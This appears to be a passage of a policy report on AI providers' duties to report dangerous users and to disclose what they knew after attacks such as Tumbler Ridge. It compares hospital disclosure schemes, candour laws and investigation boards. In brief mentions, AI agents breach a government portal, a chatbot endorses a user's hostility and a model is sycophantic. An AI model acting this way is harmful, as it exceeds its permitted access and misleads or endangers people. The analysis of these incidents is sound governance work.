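After Tumbler Ridge, Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* warned against "opening the police-reporting floodgates". He pointed out that technology companies handle almost everything people write, so a reporting duty for chatbots would presumably spread to emails and stored documents. He wanted companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and annual totals of what they disclose to the police. If the standards proved too strict, governments could work out uniform ones. He thought people should judge OpenAI on its processes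 and whether it followed them.

Geist wrote before the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would provide much of the transparency he asked for through published safety plans. Luke Neilson, a vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, thinks even those plans would lead to over-reporting. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article for the Epoch Times, he argues that companies facing vague duties and heavy penalties will send "false positives" to the police to be safe. The police, he says, could then read private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

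Neilson is right that vague duties and large fines encourage caution. But the bill requires a provider to publish its criteria for calling the police only if it has any, which is mild encouragement. He also suggests that the duty to refer people in crisis to "appropriate" services could include the RCMP. As Osler describes that duty, the chatbot directs the user to a crisis service and the user can decide whether to make contact, which is very different from sending the conversation to an officer.

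Danielle Giansante takes the opposite view in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, which argues that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk. The article appears on the website of CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, but she writes for herself and not for the clinic. She notes that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients. Companies that choose their own threshold and face no consequences for getting it wrong will tend to do nothing.

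Giansante's point about incentives is good, but the comparison with banks also supports her opponents. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, banks that face heavy fines for failing to report a crime protect themselves by reporting too much, and investigators then struggle to find the reports that matter. Most of this dispute is about the threshold for reporting, and Giansante does not propose one. A duty to report specific threats against identifiable people would produce far fewer false alarms than a duty to report anything alarming.

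So far there is little sign of excessive referrals to police. Even after months of harsh criticism, OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in a quarter, which is few for a service of its size. That figure does not show how companies would behave if they faced a legal penalty.

Geist's and Neilson's arguments also apply less to retrospective disclosure than to police referrals. A provider could be required to explain after an attack why it didn't call the police, even if it had no general duty to call them. Knowing they might have to explain could still make its staff more cautious, but a company that had recorded a sensible reason could present it.

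### Why a provider might look less

Neilson expects providers to monitor more and keep more data. A rule that punishes providers for what they knew could instead lead them to read fewer conversations and delete data sooner, so that they would know less.

In an invented example, a provider expects one of its users to carry out an attack next year. Monitoring would cost $5 million and would have a 40% chance of preventing the attack. If the attack happens anyway and the records show that staff had seen the warnings, the provider pays $100 million in damages. If nobody looked and the data is gone, the victims can prove very little, so the provider pays $20 million.

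With monitoring, the expected cost is $5 million plus 60% of $100 million, or $65 million. Without monitoring, it is $20 million. A provider that cared only about money would stop monitoring, even though monitoring might save lives.

| Rule (invented figures) | Expected cost with monitoring | Expected cost without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The provider pays mainly for what its staff knew | $65 million | $20 million |
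| It must also keep the data | $65 million | $50 million |
| It must keep the data, but pays half as much if staff made a reasonable, recorded decision | $35 million | $50 million |
| It must keep the data, and pays in full for failing to look | $65 million | $100 million |

A duty to keep data gives a provider more to lose by not monitoring, because victims can use the data to show what the provider would have found. In this example, though, the provider has a reason to monitor only if the law also treats honest mistakes more leniently or holds it liable for failing to monitor. Real companies have other reasons to monitor, such as catching fraud and protecting their reputations, so they are probably less tempted to avoid it than the provider in this example.

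Making providers liable for failing to look for warning signs would push them to read everyone's conversations closely, as Neilson fears. Requiring them to keep every conversation for years would create a huge store of private information that thieves could steal and litigants could seek. A narrower duty to keep records could cover only flagged accounts and the staff's notes about them, but providers could then keep fewer records by flagging fewer accounts.

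A duty to report what a company knows produces very few reports if the company doesn't search. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports and Meta's services made more than 30 million. The companies run different services, and encryption explains some of the gap, so the figures don't measure how hard each company tried to find the material.

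Staff can also avoid writing things down. A manager may ask a reviewer to phone with her doubts instead of emailing them, and a retention rule can't preserve doubts that were never recorded. A court or regulator could require a provider to write down its reason whenever it bans someone for violent content without calling the police, and could hold a missing reason against the company.

### Do hospitals that admit mistakes face more claims?

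Companies often assume that telling victims about a mistake invites lawsuits. Hospitals long assumed the same, and some of them have tested it.

Before 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually passed claims to its defence lawyers. In July 2001 it began to investigate each claim. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found none, it explained why and fought the claim. It later extended the programme to injuries that its own staff reported. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares the period before the programme with the years after the health system fully adopted it in February 2003.

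| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospital's liability costs also fell by 59% relative to its revenue. The figure for the time to resolve a claim compares the periods before and after July 2001.

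The programme may not have caused all of the improvement. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospital also employed nearly all its doctors, had its own insurer and usually settled in its own name, so a doctor who admitted an error seldom had a settlement recorded against her. Most importantly for AI companies, the hospital offered money as well as information. Kachalia and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to an organisation that discloses errors without offering compensation.

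The Michigan figures also provide some evidence on whether disclosure discourages organisations from looking for problems. Staff evidently did not stop reporting incidents when the hospital began telling patients about them. Reports to its risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. The increase had begun before the programme, from 360 reports in 1998, so openness may not have caused it.

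Later research in Massachusetts was also encouraging. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that only 5% of the events in a similar programme led to claims or lawsuits. The study covered 989 events at six hospitals, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. But 91% of the events did not qualify for compensation, so many would probably not have led to a claim even without the programme.

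A stronger study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had these programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs were better at some of the four, most other measures did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. This supports the claim that openness with compensation need not cost more, but gives less support to the idea that it saves a lot of money.

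Laws that merely encourage apologies have a more mixed record. Many American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a study by Ho and Liu, which found that malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with such laws. But in 2019 McMichael and Van Horn found that the laws made lawsuits more likely and payments larger for doctors who do not regularly operate. They found no substantial effect for surgeons, whose patients are more likely to know the risks already. Other doctors' patients may first learn from an apology that something went wrong.

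AI providers probably have more in common with those other doctors. A family whose relative dies in a shooting has no reason to suspect that a chatbot company had reviewed the attacker's account, so disclosure could well lead to lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have brought. Those lawsuits would cost the company money, but they are a poor argument for secrecy, because some of the families may have good claims. An AI provider that wanted Michigan's results would also have to follow Michigan in offering money. This would be harder for it than for a hospital, because someone else carried out the shooting and the provider may dispute that it owed the victims anything.

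### Candour as a legal duty

England introduced a legal duty of candour for health and care providers after a scandal over neglect at a hospital in Stafford. It has applied to National Health Service (NHS) bodies since November 2014 and to private providers registered with the care regulator since April 2015. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose and he needs a week in intensive care. The hospital must tell him or his family as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what it knows, explain what it will investigate and apologise. It must then confirm this in writing. An apology is not in itself an admission of liability under English law.

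The penalties for breaking the duty are small. The first hospital trust to be prosecuted, in Plymouth, was fined £1,600 in 2020 and had to pay several times that in costs. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write that 25 years of experience have shown how difficult it is to make people reliably honest after harm. They note that most harm comes from failures in teams and systems, and that people tend to minimise what went wrong and hope the problem will go away. An AI company should expect its own staff to do the same.

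The NHS duty is still a useful model. It binds private companies and applies once harm occurs, whether or not anyone sues. Patients learn the known facts before the investigation is complete. AI providers would need a different rule on whom to tell, because the people harmed may be strangers to the company and the records may belong to someone else.

Parliament is considering a broader British duty in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or "Hillsborough Law". The bill is named after the 1989 stadium disaster in Sheffield in which 97 Liverpool football fans died. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans. Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on July 14 and that the House of Lords was expected to approve it within weeks. But on November 26,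 UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed a Lords text of October 21 as the current version, so the bill was not yet law.

Under the July text of the bill, as described in the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), public authorities and officials would have to tell an inquiry or a coroner, without being asked, if they had relevant information. Once directed, they would have to hand it over, point out what was especially significant and correct any errors. Anyone who intentionally obstructed an inquiry by breaking this duty could go to prison for up to two years. NHS organisations count as public authorities, according to the law firm Capsticks' *Hillsborough Law Bill the headlines*. The duty would also cover intelligence agencies, but their staff would give secret material to the head of their agency, who would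 pass it on or apply to restrict its disclosure.

A private company would be bound only if it had a responsibility under health and safety law in connection with the incident, or if it had a direct contract with a public authority and its service had a significant impact on the public. If the NHS bought a mental health chatbot that gave patients dangerous advice, the provider could well be covered. The contract rule would not cover OpenAI if someone used ordinary ChatGPT at home. A family's lawyer might rely on the health and safety rule, since British employers have duties to protect the public from risks their business creates, but it is far from clear that a court would apply it to a conversation with a chatbot.

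If Parliament extended the duty to AI providers, it would fill a gap in the coroner's current powers. In the warehouse case, the company would have to tell the coroner that it held relevant records, and after a direction it would have to point out the reviewer's note, even if nobody outside the company suspected it existed. But the duty applies only to the kinds of inquiry and investigation the bill covers. It also leaves legal privilege in place, so the company could still withhold the internal review by having its lawyers commission it.

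## Who should establish what a provider knew, and what should the report contain?

A duty of candour can oblige a company to hand over its records, but somebody still has to read them, question the staff and write down what happened. That could be the provider itself, a regulator, a public inquiry or a permanent investigation board. The United States had such a board for computer security from 2022 until January 2025. Its history shows what a permanent board can achieve, as in its investigation of Microsoft, and how easily a government can get rid of one.

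### How a board got Microsoft to correct itself

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and about 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They forged logins with a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that the company's systems use to certify that someone has logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft on June 16.

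In a post on September 6, Microsoft said that a system had crashed in 2021, that a snapshot of its memory containing the key had ended up on the ordinary corporate network, and that the hackers had probably found it there. Microsoft added that its technical investigation "has concluded". According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had never found a snapshot containing the key, but it left the post as it was.

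The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had set up the board, which consisted of government officials and private experts, to study major intrusions. In a November 2023 interview with the board, Microsoft acknowledged that the post was inaccurate and said it had not decided whether to update it. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would underestimate their own risk. The board asked again in writing, and Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would reveal confidential legal advice. Microsoft published a correction on March 12, 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

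The board could not issue subpoenas, but Microsoft cooperated, presumably knowing that the board would publish whatever it found. Outsiders had already noticed gaps in Microsoft's earlier posts, but only the board got the company to admit the error. Microsoft then took four more months to correct it publicly.

The board never found out how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft lacked the logs that might have shown it. An investigator who keeps asking questions can get a company to correct its story, but can't recover records that nobody kept. The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. An AI provider could keep a log of who opened each flagged conversation. Such a log would take up little space and reveal little about the user.

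DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board in law, but Congress had not passed it by January 20, 2025, when the new Trump administration removed the members of every DHS advisory committee. The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the dismissals also emptied the department's AI Safety and Security Board. In February, the nominee for deputy secretary told senators that DHS would reconstitute the review board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025) at the end of May complained that DHS had already had more than four months to do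 so.

Robert Joyce, a former board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its security. Microsoft had announced its main security programme in November 2023, during the investigation, so it is hard to tell how much of that effort was due to the board.

### Four candidates

The provider can start work on the day of an attack and knows its own systems best, but it also has the most to lose from an honest answer. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, objects to relying on OpenAI's promises. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that Altman offered Canadian officials internal changes in place of government oversight. The offers did include some outside scrutiny. Canadian experts would get access to the company's safety office,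 and BetaKit reports that OpenAI would consider how they could help review high-risk cases involving Canadian users. But a company that invites experts can usually decide what they see and for how long.

The Australian Medicare breach shows the problem with timing. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agents had breached the portal in June. Australia's prime minister said the company told his government only on September 10, in a message to a general email inbox. So the company was slow to detect the breach and then took at least ten days to report it.

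A regulator can demand records and order changes. However, staff may be guarded with an agency that can fine their employer, and the agency may have to judge whether its own rules were too weak. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues for separating companies, regulators and investigators, as aviation does. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them.

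A public inquiry can look beyond the provider to the police, the health service and gun licensing. Two opposition politicians in British Columbia want one for Tumbler Ridge as well as the coroner's inquest, according to the Conservative Party of BC. But each inquiry has to hire new experts, and the government that would set this one up announced its own lawsuit against OpenAI in September. The inquiry would also have trouble compelling witnesses in San Francisco. US federal courts can order people to give evidence for a foreign tribunal, but the inquiry would have to persuade a judge that it counts as one. A provincial inquiry also can't move to California the way the first Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs did. They withdrew their suit in British Columbia and filed in California instead, as Canadian Lawyer's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* reports.

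| Investigator | Power to compel | Independence | Technical skill | Speed | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Over its own staff only | Weak | Best on its own systems | Can start at once | Good for its own records |
| A regulator | Strong, if the law provides it | Moderate | Varies | Moderate | Mostly firms that operate in its territory |
| A public inquiry | Strong at home | Strong, unless the government has a stake | Has to hire it | Often years | Weak |
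| A standing board | Depends on its statute | Strong, if nobody can dismiss members at will | Strong, with permanent staff | Seven months in the Microsoft case | Weak alone, better with foreign partners |

A standing board looks like the best choice if a statute gives it subpoena power and its members secure terms. It could also solve much of the problem of investigating across borders by copying aviation, where the country in which a plane crashes leads the investigation and the country that manufactured it takes part. A Canadian board could lead an investigation into Tumbler Ridge while an American one questioned OpenAI's staff.

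### What the current proposals would cover

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. Johnson reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic experts, but would not assign legal fault. It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. In the invented hospital case, the board might be able to ask the engineer about the April episode. It would not cover Tumbler Ridge, because planning a shooting with a chatbot's help does not involve an AI agent hacking a computer.

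Other bills are less ambitious or less developed. A bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) in July would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Officials such as the commerce secretary would choose its members, which could leave it as dependent on the government of the day as the cyber board was. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported another proposal in November. Capitol Releases described a bill that would have developers file a first report and add to it as they learned more. Those additions would be a natural place to disclose earlier warnings, if the form had a field for them.

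*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports a different complaint from Republicans, who think federal agencies are failing to enforce existing laws. That is a reasonable objection to creating a new agency for every problem. But enforcement starts from a suspected breach of the law, and no one has shown that a reporting law required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025.

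Researchers have paid more attention to what companies should record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to preserve technical logs and also organisational records, including who approved a decision and how staff could escalate a concern. This comes closest to a rule about what people knew beforehand. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) concentrates on activity logs, system documentation and the tools an agent used. If an agent switched off a hospital alarm, those records would help explain why, but they would not explain a manager's decision to keep selling the agent. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that providers decide in advance which events count as incidents, including near misses. After a death, a company would then find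 it harder to argue that an earlier episode had not been worth reporting.

A confidential scheme also has some support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues from Europe's aviation rules that governments can require reports without punishing the people who make them, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. Its proposal would give courts and researchers more detail than the public, and would replace narrative with broad categories so that readers could not identify anyone. Those categories would work well for counting incidents, but one such as "referral declined" would leave out the manager's reasons for declining.

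The usual objections are that companies will withhold information to protect trade secrets and that officials will receive more reports than they can read. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but note that some researchers still want every incident and near miss reported. For chatbots, the reports would be useless if every dismissed flag counted as a near miss. It would be better to count only cases where staff later learned that a warning they had dismissed was real.

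### What employees can safely reveal

Official statements tend to leave out disagreement. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had debated whether to call the police, and learned of Facebook's internal research from Frances Haugen's leak.

Employees' accounts have weaknesses too. An unnamed source may have seen only part of the file, remember being more certain than they were, or pass a user's private messages to a reporter. If employees could talk safely to an investigator, the investigator could check their memories against the notes, and nobody would need to leak a transcript.

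California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not protect employees who go to the press.

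These protections would probably not help a reviewer who thought her company should have reported a user like the Tumbler Ridge attacker. They cover employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk, which generally means one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, poses a specific and substantial danger. California's general whistleblower law covers many more employees, but it protects reports of suspected legal violations, and a decision not to call the police may not break any law.

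A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would fit her case better, because it covered reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety from AI. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and sometimes protects people who go public, for example if they have already reported the problem and nobody has taken appropriate action. The directive would still not cover reports of a bad decision that broke no rule. The simplest solution would be to protect any employee or contractor who gives an official investigator information about a death.

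### Disclosure in four stages

The provider should immediately preserve the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, the model version, the flags, the case notes, staff messages about the case and the referral threshold in force at the time. It should also preserve files on similar users from the same months, because investigators can't judge a decision without them. To protect those users, the provider could lock the copies of their files until an investigator asks for them and delete the copies when the case closes.

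Investigators should then get all relevant material, unredacted, and be able to interview staff. Microsoft's reply about legal advice shows how legal confidentiality could prevent this. A law could allow a company to show investigators a confidential legal document without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Providers should also share early findings even if they are unsure of them. Microsoft instead delayed contacting the US cybersecurity agency until it could confirm more details. But providers should label any theory as a theory. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that a mistaken early theory led British investigators to spend their first two days collecting victims' devices.

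Families should hear the basic facts within days or weeks, once the police agree that this won't harm their investigation. They need to know whether the user had an account with the provider, whether anyone had read its contents, whether the company had banned the user or called the police, and who will investigate. A person should tell them, because they may not trust a message. Some victims of the Microsoft intrusion thought the company's warnings were spam, and Congressman Don Bacon suspected that his was fraudulent, so the FBI arranged to contact the account owners itself.

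The public report can wait until investigators have tested the evidence. A year would be a reasonable limit, with a short interim statement if the work takes longer. The report should name the company but identify staff only by role, and summarise the conversations instead of reprinting them. If the company publishes an error in the meantime, it should have to correct the error within days of finding out.

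### A model report

A useful report would cover the timeline, who saw what, the rule in force, any dissent, the reasons given, similar flags and later changes. It should also describe the chatbot's replies, so that the provider can't present only the user's half of the conversation. The table applies these headings to the invented warehouse case, in which a man wrote to a chatbot about his former supervisor and later attacked him.

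| Heading | What the report would contain |
|---|---|
| Timeline | March 16–19: the user writes on four evenings. March 19, 9:40 p.m.: a classifier flags the conversation. March 20, 10:05 a.m.: a reviewer bans the account. March 20, 4:30 p.m.: a manager declines to call the police. June 11: the attack. June 12: the company finds the account and contacts the police. |
| Who saw what | The reviewer read the whole conversation. The manager read the case note and two excerpts. Nobody else opened the file before June 12. |
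| The chatbot's replies | It suggested a lawyer on the first evening and a crisis line on the third. On the second it agreed that the supervisor "deserved" to suffer. |
| Rule in force | Refer a user if the risk to others is both credible and imminent. |
| Dissent | The reviewer wrote in the note that the man might be dangerous. At 4:50 p.m. she asked for a second opinion, and nobody replied. |
| Reasons given | The manager wrote that day that the user had mentioned no date or weapon. In an interview in August she added that she had been worried about his privacy, but her note does not mention this. |
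| Comparable flags | From January to March, reviewers judged 212 users possibly dangerous, and the company referred 31. Of the other 181, investigators found that two had hurt someone, including this user, and 121 had no known violence. They could not trace 58. |
| Later changes | May 1: the company removed "imminent" from the rule but did not recheck old cases. July 6: it began to require a second reader whenever a reviewer and a manager disagree. |

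A newspaper with only the first two dates might report that the company had flagged the attacker and done nothing. The full table supports more specific criticism. The manager decided without reading the conversation, the reviewer's request went unanswered, and the company changed its rule six weeks before the attack without revisiting a case the new rule might have covered. In the manager's defence, the table also shows that most of the traceable users in similar cases were not known to have been violent.

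The entry on reasons separates what the manager wrote in March from what she remembered in August, so readers can give the note more weight. Some entries will be less precise. Sidhu and colleagues describe handling uncertain dates by marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, and investigators could use the same labels for who had read a file.

Information about the comparable flags would probably take the most work to gather. OpenAI may already have some of it, if it reassessed its old flags as Solomon asked. But only the police or another public body could find out what most of the flagged users did afterwards.

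### The main disagreements

The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that companies can be surprisingly frank when nobody forces them. OpenAI explained its sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week, in more detail than any American law would have required. If a law had prescribed what the explanation must contain, OpenAI's lawyers might have supplied only the minimum. The argument for a legal duty is that companies have the least reason to volunteer the most damaging facts. Markey says the public is learning about AI-enabled cyberattacks "piecemeal", and Microsoft left a known error online for months while cooperating with a government board. The argument for a legal duty is stronger after a death, when families can't be expected to depend on a company's goodwill. For near misses, a voluntary and confidential scheme may bring in more honest reports.

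People also disagree about whom to protect. A reviewer may have an hour to apply a rule she did not write, and publishing her name could expose her to threats, so there is a good case for withholding it and not punishing honest mistakes. Companies also want protection, and argue that they would speak more freely if plaintiffs couldn't use their answers. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU AI Act from liability. But a company chooses the threshold and the staffing, and complete immunity would leave injured people to bear the losses its choices caused. The American rule for air crashes is a sensible compromise, because it keeps investigators' conclusions about the cause out of court but lets plaintiffs use the facts.

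Confidential reports protect users' privacy and the details of how a provider detects dangerous people. They may also be more candid. But they rely on the recipient to act. The FAA, for example, did too little with TWA's 1970 letter about unclear clearances. If the letter had been public, pilots at other airlines could have acted on it without waiting for the agency.
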